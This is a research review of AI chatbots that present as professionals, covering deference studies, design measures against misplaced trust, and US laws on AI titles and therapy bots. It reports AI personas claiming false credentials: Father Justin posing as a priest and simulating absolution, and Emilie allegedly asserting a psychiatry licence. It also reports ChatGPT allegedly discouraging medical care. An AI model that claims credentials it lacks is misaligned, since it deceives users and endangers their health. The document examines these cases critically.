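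Later that year, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found altered videos of real health experts promoting supplements. One of the experts was David Taylor-Robinson, a professor at the University of Liverpool. A viewer who looked him up would have found real qualifications, so checking could again have made the false advice more convincing.

These videos may gain more from looking human than from looking medical, since participants in Reis and colleagues' study gave lower ratings to advice attributed to AI. A clear AI label might therefore reduce a video's influence even if the presenter still wore a white coat. ESET and Full Fact documented the videos but not viewers' behavior, so their work doesn't show how many people bought a supplement because a doctor seemed to recommend it.

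### Father Justin

At least one developer has taken away a persona's costume and title. In April 2024, Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched an AI character called Father Justin. The avatar wore a priest's black clothes and clerical collar, with the Italian town of Assisi in the background.

Users soon reported that the character claimed to be a real priest. It reportedly simulated hearing a confession and granting absolution, and told someone that a baby could be baptised with Gatorade in an emergency. In Catholic teaching, baptism requires water, and only a priest can absolve sins.

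Catholic Answers' president, Christopher Check, said the organisation had chosen the role of a priest partly to convey knowledge and authority. After several days of criticism, it replaced Father Justin with "Justin", a lay theologian in ordinary clothes, and kept the service running.

The two reported mistakes need different fixes. The advice about Gatorade was factually wrong, and Justin could repeat it even without the collar unless Catholic Answers also corrected the system. The absolution was invalid because a priest's power to absolve comes from ordination, so a more accurate model can't solve that problem. Removing the costume and title might, if users then stopped asking for confession.

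Nobody appears to have measured whether users deferred less to Justin than to Father Justin. A simple before-and-after comparison would be unreliable, because news coverage probably brought in many people who only wanted to catch the character making mistakes.

### Alleged reliance on ChatGPT

Lawsuits filed in 2026 allege that people relied on medical advice from ChatGPT, which has no white coat or "Dr" title, with serious consequences. In July, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs. He argues that ChatGPT was practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI says ChatGPT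 is not intended to replace medical professionals.

A Florida pastor sued OpenAI over health advice from ChatGPT, alleging that the advice was "often couched with spiritual guidance" (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). For a pastor, religious language might have been an authority cue, or it might just have made the advice feel personal.

Another suit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

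If these allegations are true, people can rely on an AI in ways that endanger them even when it has no role costume. This fits the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but it doesn't mean titles are harmless. Winters might have waited even longer if the same advice had come from "Dr. ChatGPT", or he might have become suspicious sooner. We also can't tell from the suits how common such harm is, since people whom ChatGPT sent to hospital in time have no reason to sue.

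In Pennsylvania's case, Emilie had the title "Doctor of psychiatry" and claimed to hold a licence, but the only user whose conversation the state describes was an investigator testing the system, so the case doesn't show how ordinary users responded. Comparing Emilie's users with ChatGPT's wouldn't isolate the title's effect, because someone who seeks out a "Doctor of psychiatry" may already be readier to accept a diagnosis, and the two products differ in much more than the title.

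### What health professionals think

MacNeill, MacNeill and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring health professionals' views on the depiction of conversational agents*, interviewed eight physicians, eight nurses and eight mental health professionals in Canada about chatbots and avatars that look like health professionals. Most of the 24 focused on the drawbacks and thought developers should use such depictions cautiously, if at all.

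One psychotherapist called it "completely unethical in a way and fraud" for an AI to claim to be a cardiologist or clinical psychologist. A nurse who worked with vulnerable pregnant women thought some of them might believe the program was their actual nurse. A social worker worried that people would have a bad experience with a chatbot and conclude that they had tried counselling and it didn't work. This could harm even people who rejected the chatbot's advice, by putting them off seeing a human therapist.

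Nurses and mental health professionals raised misrepresentation more often than physicians did. The researchers speculate that these groups have less prestige and so depend more on titles and uniforms to assert their authority. Physicians talked more about stereotypes. One said a typical lab coat could give patients fixed ideas about how a doctor should guide them. A nurse thought an Indigenous woman might be less inclined to use a program that looked like a white male doctor. A medical costume could therefore make some patients rely on the program less.

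The professionals also saw benefits. Several thought a familiar role would make patients, especially older ones, more comfortable, and one physician expected people to be more likely to follow the AI's recommendations. MacNeill and colleagues add that following the advice would help only if it was sound.

The interviews took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, and only two of the 24 interviewees had used a health chatbot. Their view that these programs lack expertise is less convincing now that AI outperforms physicians on some difficult diagnostic tests. But their objection to false qualifications doesn't depend on accuracy, since even an accurate model has no licence.

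They were also predicting how patients would react, and people have often misjudged the influence of uniforms and titles. One nurse imagined a patient who thinks "This is a fake nurse" and trusts it anyway because it looks like a nurse. If many patients reacted like that, telling them the nurse was an AI would not be enough to stop them deferring to it.

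## Which design and disclosure measures reduce misplaced deference in tests

Researchers have tried several measures on AI advice, including telling patients that a nurse persona is an AI, adding disclaimers, hedging the wording, declining to answer, and making people think before they see the answer. Nearly all of the experiments used plain AI advisers, so the measures may not work equally well on a persona like Dr Sarah.

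A useful measure lowers the share of wrong advice that people follow (*w*) more than the share of right advice they follow (*r*), and often it has to lower *w* much more. An adviser that is right 90% of the time gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so *w* has to fall more than nine times as far as *r* for users to be right more often. If following wrong advice does five times as much damage as missing right advice, *w* has to fall more than 1.8 times as far as *r* for the measure to do more good than harm. A warning that only makes people warier could therefore help users of an unreliable chatbot but harm users of a reliable one.

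### Disclaimers

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to read 15 chatbot replies about five health problems, such as chest pain and heartburn. Seven replies had a disclaimer. Depending on the reply, 50% to 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion when there was a disclaimer, and 41% to 88% when there wasn't. The 41% may be a mistake, because the published ranges for agreement, neutrality and disagreement leave more than a fifth of the answers to that reply unaccounted for.

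Even if its figures were accurate, the survey couldn't show what effect the disclaimers had. Only one of the seven replies with a disclaimer gave wrong advice, compared with four of the eight without. People have good reason to want a second opinion on bad advice, so this imbalance could have hidden a real effect. The wording of the disclaimers also varied, and everyone read the replies in the same order, so people may have grown warier or more tired as they went on. To isolate the effect, the researchers would have needed to add the same disclaimer to the same reply for a random half of the participants.

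*To Rely or Not to Rely?* describes a randomised test with 400 US crowdworkers. They answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and made two estimates, such as the number of jellybeans in a picture. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. The researchers supplied good and bad advice equally often.

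One group saw the plain advice. A second also saw a reminder to verify it because the AI might not know the full context. A third saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The table covers cases where the participant and the AI disagreed at first. For the estimates, any movement toward the advice counts as following it, and advice counts as "wrong" if it would not have improved the person's first guess.

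| Version of the advice | Logic: right followed | Logic: wrong followed | Estimates: right followed | Estimates: wrong followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Answer implied, not stated | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the logic questions, the reminder led people to follow wrong advice less often and right advice at least as often. Their *d′*, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, rose from about 0.26 to 0.70. The reminder added little time, but people rated the advice as less helpful.

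This is the best evidence that a disclaimer can work, but it is fragile. The researchers compared the ratio *r*/*w* with the plain version twelve times, across three measures, two tasks and several definitions of following. Only this comparison was significant (p = 0.04). If the twelve were unrelated, at least one would look this strong by chance nearly 40% of the time. None of the measures significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers. Each participant saw the reminder only four times, and someone who sees it under every reply for a year may stop reading it.

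*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) takes this experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more easily than behaviour. That conclusion seems fair for the estimates but too pessimistic for the logic questions, where behaviour did change.

Watching what people do is a better test of a disclaimer than asking them whether it influenced them. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated the influence of disclaimers on short pieces of advice. The average rating was 3.40 out of 5 for a bold disclaimer at the end and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. One participant became more confident in the information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

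None of these tests included a reply from "Dr Sarah" with the disclaimer "I am not a doctor" under it. Unlike a general reminder to check the facts, that disclaimer contradicts the persona's title, so users have to decide which to believe.

### Telling people it is an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants saw messages about public policy with a label naming an AI as the author, a label naming a human, or no label. The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to how far views moved or how accurate participants thought the message was, even though 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it.

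Other researchers have found that labels do affect people's judgments. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another experiment, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source was less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

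These results conflict less than they seem to, because an AI label can lower people's opinion of a source without changing what they do. The label probably matters most when people would otherwise think the advice came from a human expert. In Landrum and colleagues' study, for example, participants found a human nurse's advice more credible than an AI nurse's. Disclosure therefore does less for app users who already know that Dr Sarah is a chatbot.

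People can also recognise an influence and still give in to it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a preset ranking, and then ranked them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% otherwise. Participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but still moved toward the AI's ranking. There was no correct ranking, so this wasn't necessarily misplaced deference. But a patient might similarly be swayed by a white coat they know is only a costume.

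None of these studies compared how disclosure affects deference to right advice with how it affects deference to wrong advice, so it is unknown whether disclosure meets the standard.

### Hedges and highlighted words

The way an AI words its uncertainty can greatly affect how often people rely on its answers. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. The gap between 4% and 96% is much too large to be due to chance.

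*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", reduced people's reliance on a language model's answers.

A hedge improves people's decisions only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. A chatbot that hedges every answer will make people less likely to follow any of its advice, including good advice about a dangerous symptom.

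Users may not notice milder hedges. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, one wrong reply attributed a headache with visual disturbance to "probably just eye strain or dehydration". Participants still rated it slightly above the midpoint for sounding confident, and 36% thought it was accurate.

Highlighting individual words has produced contradictory results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, it made people less likely to follow wrong advice on the logic questions, but it seemed to make them less likely to follow correct advice too. It also slowed them down and made them think the advice was less accurate and helpful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect errors. A display that attached uncertainty to relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because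 they treated it as a substitute for checking.

Part of the trouble may be that *To Rely or Not to Rely?* based its highlighting on the probability the model assigned to each word. A model can split probability between two synonyms and still assign high probability to a false claim.

### Stating strengths and weaknesses

Designers can also tell users where an AI tends to go wrong. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) had 272 people use details such as age, education and job to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000. Some worked alone, while others saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. One group also saw how often the AI was right about similar people, and another also saw its confidence in each prediction. Everyone learned the right answer after each of the 40 decisions.

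People who saw the prediction along with its accuracy for similar people had 2.2 times the odds of following right advice, compared with people who saw only the prediction. Their odds of following wrong advice did not change significantly overall because two opposite effects roughly cancelled out.

The researchers chose the examples so that the accuracy figure was low for half of the AI's errors and misleadingly high for the other half. A low figure cut the odds of following a wrong prediction by about 45%, while a high one raised them by about 88%. If half of people would have followed a wrong prediction anyway, about 36% would follow it after seeing a low figure and 65% after seeing a high one. At those rates, people follow less wrong advice overall only if the figure is low for slightly more than half of the errors.

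Predicting an AI's mistakes is difficult, and the model that Behzad and colleagues trained to do it was right only 66% of the time. Confidence scores could also mislead users. When the AI was wrong and overconfident, the scores multiplied the odds that users followed it by 2.8, though the two kinds of information did not differ significantly.

People's decisions improved a little, from 79.0% correct with predictions alone to 81.5% with accuracy figures and 82.5% with confidence scores. Someone who accepted every prediction would have been right 80% of the time.

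The equivalent for a health chatbot would be a statement, based on the developer's accuracy measurements, that it is usually right about rashes but often wrong about drug interactions.

### Sources that users can open

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested right and wrong answers, with or without explanations and with or without sources. Clickable sources increased people's reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on both, but people relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself, presumably because they could spot the contradiction.

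Sources made people rely more on correct advice and less on wrong advice. They helped less in Chanda and colleagues' study, where dermatology doctors mostly gave up right answers when they thought a citation supported a wrong one. Sources can't prevent misplaced deference when people misread them or are reassured just because they are there.

How easily people can check an answer probably matters too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A link to the right paragraph of a medicine leaflet might therefore protect users much better than a link to a 40-page guideline.

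### Declining to answer

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to an AI that sometimes gives no advice, in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They analysed data from 455 people who each made eight decisions about personal finance. Some participants received AI advice every time. The others were told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it then displayed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions.

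Among the quarter of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3% switched to the AI's recommendation on the last decisions if it had sometimes abstained, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Among everyone else, acceptance was lower with abstention (68.1% against 73.4%), but that drop was not significant in the main analysis. The two groups did differ significantly in how they responded to abstention.

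For the self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented fatigue rather than created enthusiasm. When their first choice was poor, those who got constant advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. Among those whose adviser sometimes abstained, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%, and they also reported less mental effort. People's self-rated skill predicted how they responded to abstention, but their actual accuracy did not.

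All the advice in this experiment was correct, so the results can't show whether abstention makes people follow more wrong advice. Self-rated experts who become more willing to accept an AI's recommendations could well accept more of its mistakes.

Abstention could still reduce harm by removing some of those mistakes. If a chatbot would be wrong on 20 of 100 questions and users follow 40% of its wrong answers, it misleads them eight times. If it declines ten of those 20 questions, it misleads them five times, even if they now follow half of its remaining wrong answers. This depends on the chatbot recognising which questions to decline. The AI in the experiment abstained at random, which only withheld good advice.

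### Making users think first

Cognitive forcing requires people to reason for themselves before they can accept a system's answer, for example by asking for their own judgement first or withholding part of the advice. In the best-known test, by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, it significantly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026).

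Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing with generative AI. Their 214 participants did writing tasks in which an AI proposed a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some had to do both. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. But participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a company that relied on users' preferences would probably choose the less effective question. Asking both questions did not add to the benefit and may have reduced it.

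The implied answers in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* were also a form of forcing, because people had to work out what the AI was recommending. They followed wrong advice much less often in both tasks. On the estimates, they also followed right advice much less often, perhaps because finishing the calculation didn't seem worth the effort. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw the plain version.

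Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment with 373 people in which three versions of forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was greatest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most.

The most extreme design is a chatbot that gives no advice. Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel (2026), in *Trust by Design*, built one that only asks reflective questions based on what the user has said. In a small trial, students rated the experience well above that of a version without dialogue, so people don't necessarily dislike being made to think. Withholding all advice prevents users from following wrong advice from the chatbot, but it also deprives them of correct advice. That may be acceptable for someone working through a personal problem, but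 not for someone who needs to know whether two drugs are safe together.

Reliance experiments usually have people answer before they see the AI's advice, which is itself a kind of forcing. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* used this procedure partly because showing the advice immediately can produce artificially high over-reliance among paid participants with no stake in the question. But many people ask a chatbot before forming a view of their own, and these experiments may underestimate how often they over-rely on it.

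### Taking off the coat

The most direct remedy is to remove an AI adviser's title or coat, but nobody appears to have published a test of how much less often people then follow wrong advice. Tohyama and colleagues compared a coat with a hoodie but recorded only opinions, and Catholic Answers apparently didn't measure deference after it removed Father Justin's collar. Removing a costume would probably solve only part of the problem, because people also defer to plain chatbots, as they did in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

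A good experiment would use one stored set of answers from a single language model that had no information about the role, so the wording and accuracy would stay the same. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of four versions: a chatbot called "Sarah" with an avatar in ordinary clothes, "Dr Sarah" in the same clothes, "Sarah" in a white coat, and "Dr Sarah" in a white coat. This would separate the effect of the title from that of the coat.

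Participants would answer, say, 12 questions about the doses and side effects of invented medicines, with a leaflet for each medicine one click away. The chatbot would give wrong answers to four of the questions, and participants could catch these errors by checking the leaflets. Because the medicines are invented, like the Astroten in Hofling's hospital experiment, nobody would leave with a false belief about a real drug. Participants would earn money for correct final answers and receive no feedback until the end.

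Half of the participants would answer each question before seeing the advice, so researchers could identify who abandoned a correct answer. The other half would see the advice immediately, as ordinary users do. If the title affected only the second group, that would suggest thinking first protects people from its influence.

The main results would be *r* and *w* for each version. Researchers should collect trust ratings last and not depend on them, because Rahman and colleagues found no detectable change in people's ratings of the AI even when their decisions changed. Recording who opened the leaflets would show whether a title makes people stop checking, as Chaiken's theory predicts.

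Such an experiment is feasible. If each person's responses to the four wrong answers are moderately correlated (0.3), about 450 participants in total would give an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point effect of the title, and about 2,300 would give the same chance of detecting a four-point effect. These are the two effect sizes estimated earlier for a white coat. Testing whether the title and coat reinforce each other would take considerably more participants.

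A fifth group could see "Dr Sarah" in the coat with "I am an AI, not a doctor" under every reply. If this group still followed more wrong advice than the group with the plain chatbot, developers could not rely on a disclaimer to undo the effect of a costume.

A follow-up study should test removing the title from a chatbot that people already know. Someone who has talked to Dr Sarah for a month may keep deferring to it after it is renamed Sarah, so a remedy that works for new users could fail for existing ones.

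### The measures compared

The table ranks the measures by how strongly the evidence suggests that each one makes people follow less wrong advice, relative to any drop in how much right advice they follow. The order is a judgement, and the evidence for the measures in the middle is similar in strength.

| Measure | Evidence | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
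| Sources users can open | One controlled experiment (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*); less encouraging results with doctors | More | Less | Time to open and read them |
| Making users think first | Several experiments, including Ghosh and colleagues; one clear failure | Much less in one task | Usually less | Frustration and extra time |
| Accuracy for similar cases | One randomised experiment (Behzad and colleagues) | More | Less if the figure is low, more if it is misleadingly high | One more figure to read |
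| Reminder to verify | One randomised experiment (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*); worked in one of two tasks | No clear change | Less on logic questions | Very little time |
| First-person hedges | Experiments showing lower reliance | Probably less | Probably less | Less useful answers if hedges are everywhere |
| Highlighting uncertain words | Two experiments with conflicting results | Unclear | Unclear | Extra time, lower opinion of the advice |
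| Declining to answer | One randomised experiment with only right advice (Wolczynski and colleagues) | More among self-rated experts | Not tested | Some questions go unanswered |
| AI disclosure | No effect on persuasion in one experiment; lower ratings in others | Not tested separately | Not tested separately | Almost none |
| Removing the title or coat | No direct test | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

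## What laws and company rules say about AI in professional roles

Lawmakers have started banning professional titles on AI systems without waiting for an experiment to show whether this makes users follow wrong advice less often. Most of the new rules come from US states, and many apply only to health care or only to mental health. The rules cover words much more reliably than white coats, clinic backgrounds or an expert manner.

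### Titles and credential claims

California has the most direct ban on titles. The state has long prohibited people from calling themselves doctors or nurses without a licence, but the law explicitly covered only individuals and corporations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *AB 489* (2025).

California's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which the governor approved that October, extended the law to AI. Developers and deployers now break the law if their system's advertising or functionality uses a protected title to imply a health-care licence, or if the wording implies that a licensed human is giving the advice.

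If an app makes clear that Dr Sarah is an AI, the second rule probably doesn't apply, because users won't think a human is answering. The first rule still might, since "Dr" can imply a medical licence. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so showing "Dr Sarah" above 50 chatbot replies could in principle count as 50 violations.

However, the act covers only a "term, letter, or phrase". The letters "MD" on an avatar's name badge could count, but a white coat or a clinic in the background would not. A developer could apparently comply by changing the character's name to Sarah and keeping the coat.

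Nevada's law comes closer to covering role costumes. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars AI providers from indicating "explicitly or implicitly" that a system, or its "avatar or embodiment", is a therapist, psychiatrist, doctor or other provider of mental health care. A court could decide that a company does this implicitly when it shows an avatar in a white coat beside a therapist's couch. But the law is about mental and behavioural health, so it probably doesn't apply to the same coat on a chatbot that discusses blood pressure.

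The Nevada law also has a gap for claims that a model makes up, because it covers only representations that the provider makes itself or "knowingly" causes the system to make. If a model invents a licence number when a user asks for one, as Emilie allegedly did in the Pennsylvania case, the provider could argue that it did not knowingly cause the claim.

The amended version of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) has no such knowledge requirement. It would bar a consumer chatbot from representing "directly or indirectly" that it is a licensed professional, including a lawyer or financial adviser. Violations could cost up to $250,000 each. The word "indirectly" might cover a costume, though the bill doesn't mention appearance.

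The bill would also require a notice, at the start of every conversation and at regular intervals, that the chatbot does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. This notice would be out of place before a recipe or an accurate explanation of a drug's side effects.

The bill's definition of a chatbot leaves out software that gives only "contextualized replies" and can't discuss topics outside a narrow purpose. A Dr Sarah that answers only questions about blood pressure might therefore be exempt, even though it looks more like a medical service than a general chatbot does.

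The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously passed the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). It had not become law by late October, when Moen found no federal statute on the subject (*state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, 2026).

### What the seven state "bans" forbid

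Ruder listed seven states as banning AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Their laws differ widely, and two do not generally forbid companies from offering such a chatbot.

| State | Main restriction on companies | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No therapy offered to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | August 2025 |
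| Maine | Much the same, with exceptions for approved research and some federally authorised tools | July 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Much the same, with exceptions for research and federally cleared tools | June 2026 |
| Vermont | No mental health services, including through AI, unless a professional provides them or they are part of an approved study | June 2026 |
| Nevada | No AI "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care, and no claims that an AI can provide it | July 2025 |
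| Tennessee | No advertising or representing an AI as a qualified mental health professional | July 2026 |
| Colorado | No wording that presents an AI's output as psychotherapy or as equivalent to a licensed therapist's services | August 2026 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* was the model for several of the others. It defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health, and a violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000. It exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so a company may be able to keep much the same chatbot by calling it a wellness tool.

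Illinois also exempts religious counselling, but only when clergy or other religious leaders provide it. A character like Father Justin is not a member of the clergy, so its maker could not safely rely on that exemption if users asked it for help with depression.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) copies much of the Illinois wording but sets no fine for offering AI therapy. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) is easier to enforce because the attorney general and private parties can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

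Tennessee's law, by contrast, is essentially a ban on titles. LexBlog (2026) says it is less than a page long and lets individuals sue. A company can apparently still offer a chatbot that discusses someone's depression, as long as it doesn't present the chatbot as a qualified professional.

The enacted text of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) mainly restricts how licensed therapists use AI and what anyone may claim about it. It is narrower than the prohibition on AI therapy chatbots that Becker's Behavioral Health describes in *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Under the law, a company may not, for example, imply that a chatbot's conversations are as confidential as a therapist's. A therapist persona could also harm people who ignore its advice, because they may tell it things they would otherwise have kept private.

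Utah lets companies offer mental health chatbots, but according to Moen, the chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before a person uses it, again after seven days away, and whenever the person asks. Ibarra (2026) reported in *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* that California's legislature considered a bill that would have let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy. Moen lists the bill as vetoed.

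A ban on AI therapy removes a therapist persona's good advice along with its bad advice, whatever the persona wears. It does not affect a doctor persona that gives advice about the heart or the skin. Nevada's phrase "specifically programmed" seems to exclude general chatbots, which people also use for emotional support. Someone in Nevada who loses access to a specialised therapy app may therefore turn to a general chatbot that nobody designed or tested for that purpose.

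Finding out whether that happens would take research on users, which the Illinois, Nevada and Colorado acts do not require. Vermont's act requires a report by 15 January 2027 on regulating mental health professionals' use of AI, but the report is not required to cover whether residents get worse advice or rely on it less.

### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Disclosure laws cover more products but do less about professional roles. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares 12 states' laws on chatbots that hold ongoing, humanlike conversations. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

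All 12 laws require clear disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, but they differ on when. New York requires a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243 requires one if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Washington's law will also require companies to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user.

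Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. The act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty.

These rules mainly protect people who might mistake a chatbot for a human. An avatar that wears a white coat, stands in a clinic and speaks like a cardiologist can comply with a rule that requires only disclosure by displaying "I am an AI". Trials haven't shown that such a label helps people reject wrong advice.

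Some of the companion laws also restrict professional claims. Nebraska's bars a chatbot from representing itself as designed to provide professional mental or behavioural health care, according to Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* (2026). Colorado's also covers other health care providers, dietitians and lawyers. But Tobey and colleagues note that every law except Hawaii's exempts chatbots with business purposes or other narrow functions. Such an exemption might cover a hospital's own Dr Sarah.

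Because the start dates are staggered, researchers might be able to measure how the notices affect users. If a company introduced the notices only in states that required them, researchers could compare users there with users elsewhere, before and after the change. The comparison would not work if the company changed its product nationwide. Researchers would also need the company's cooperation to learn which of the chatbot's answers were wrong and whether people acted on them.

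### The robot lawyer

US consumer protection law, by contrast, can penalise a company for using a professional label that overstates what its product can do. DoNotPay, which sold automated legal help, advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer.

In 2025 the commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers about the service's limitations. The company may not claim that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

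Disclosure would not have solved this problem, since customers could already tell from the word "robot" that the lawyer was a machine. The order also addresses misplaced deference more directly than a title ban would. It ties the claim to accuracy, so customers would have some reason to believe a similar claim if the company made one again.

Colorado's therapy law, by contrast, forbids wording that implies an AI's output is "equivalent to" a licensed therapist's services, with no stated exception for a company that can prove the claim. This may prevent a lot of exaggeration, but it would also stop a company from truthfully saying that its tool matched human therapists in a well-run trial.

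The order against DoNotPay binds only that company. Other companies that make similar claims without evidence still risk enforcement, but the commission has to find and pursue them one at a time. The order doesn't mention coats or courtroom backgrounds, though the commission can treat images as part of a misleading advertisement. The order's effect on how much customers trust automated legal advice is unknown.

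### Company rules

AI companies set their own rules, which they can change quickly. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets businesses give the model a persona with its own name and personality. But the model must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. This protects users who might mistake the persona for a human, but someone who already knows that Dr Sarah is an AI may never ask whether she is one. The investigator in Pennsylvania asked Emilie about a licence, not about whether it was an AI.

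OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from using its models to give tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement from a licensed professional. This rule governs the service, regardless of whether the AI persona has a coat or a title. A hospital could apparently comply while using a heavily costumed avatar if its doctors were properly involved.

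In late 2024, Character.AI said it had added stronger warnings to user-made characters with words such as "doctor" or "therapist" in their names, telling users not to rely on these characters for professional advice. A filter that checks only names would miss a character called Emilie whose professional title appears in its profile.

Written policies may partly explain why ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini made no false licence claims in Spotlight PA's test, but the test couldn't isolate the policies' effect. It also didn't measure whether users of those three chatbots deferred less.

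### The case for honesty

A ban on false titles can be justified without experiments on deference. If a chatbot claims to be a licensed psychiatrist, the claim is false whether or not anyone acts on it. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, California began protecting medical titles in 1980 to stop people from exploiting the public "by appropriating a trusted title". The state doesn't have to show that each fake doctor gave bad advice, and it is hard to see why a company should be freer to mislead people than a person is.

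A medical licence is evidence of a doctor's competence, but it also means that the doctor has duties to patients and that a regulator can investigate a complaint and take the licence away. A patient who believes a chatbot's claim to be licensed is therefore mistaken about what they can do if something goes wrong, even if the chatbot is more accurate than most doctors.

The case for banning professional titles for AI is arguably stronger if the titles have little effect on deference. If "AI nurse" makes advice no more credible than "ChatGPT", as Landrum and colleagues found, a company loses little by dropping the word "nurse". If a title has a large effect, the company gains influence from a qualification its product doesn't have. Even if the product's advice is good, the company could publish its test results and use a truthful specialist label instead.

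The Medical Board of California (2025) listed the state's attorney general, the health company Kaiser Permanente, and associations of nurses and psychologists among the supporters of AB 489, and recorded no opposition. Some of these groups have an interest in keeping competitors from using their titles, so the bans on treatment should be examined carefully, but a false licence number is still unacceptable.

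The honesty argument is weaker when a persona's appearance or manner suggests expertise than when its words claim it. White coats don't state anything, and scientists and pharmacists wear them as well as doctors. An expert manner is even harder to call dishonest, because a model may need technical language to answer accurately.

### Access, education and fiction

The most serious objection to these laws is that they could reduce access to care. The Reason Foundation, in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, argues that Nevada could prematurely deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. If AI therapists help, this is a good argument against banning them, particularly for people who can't afford a human therapist or face a long wait.

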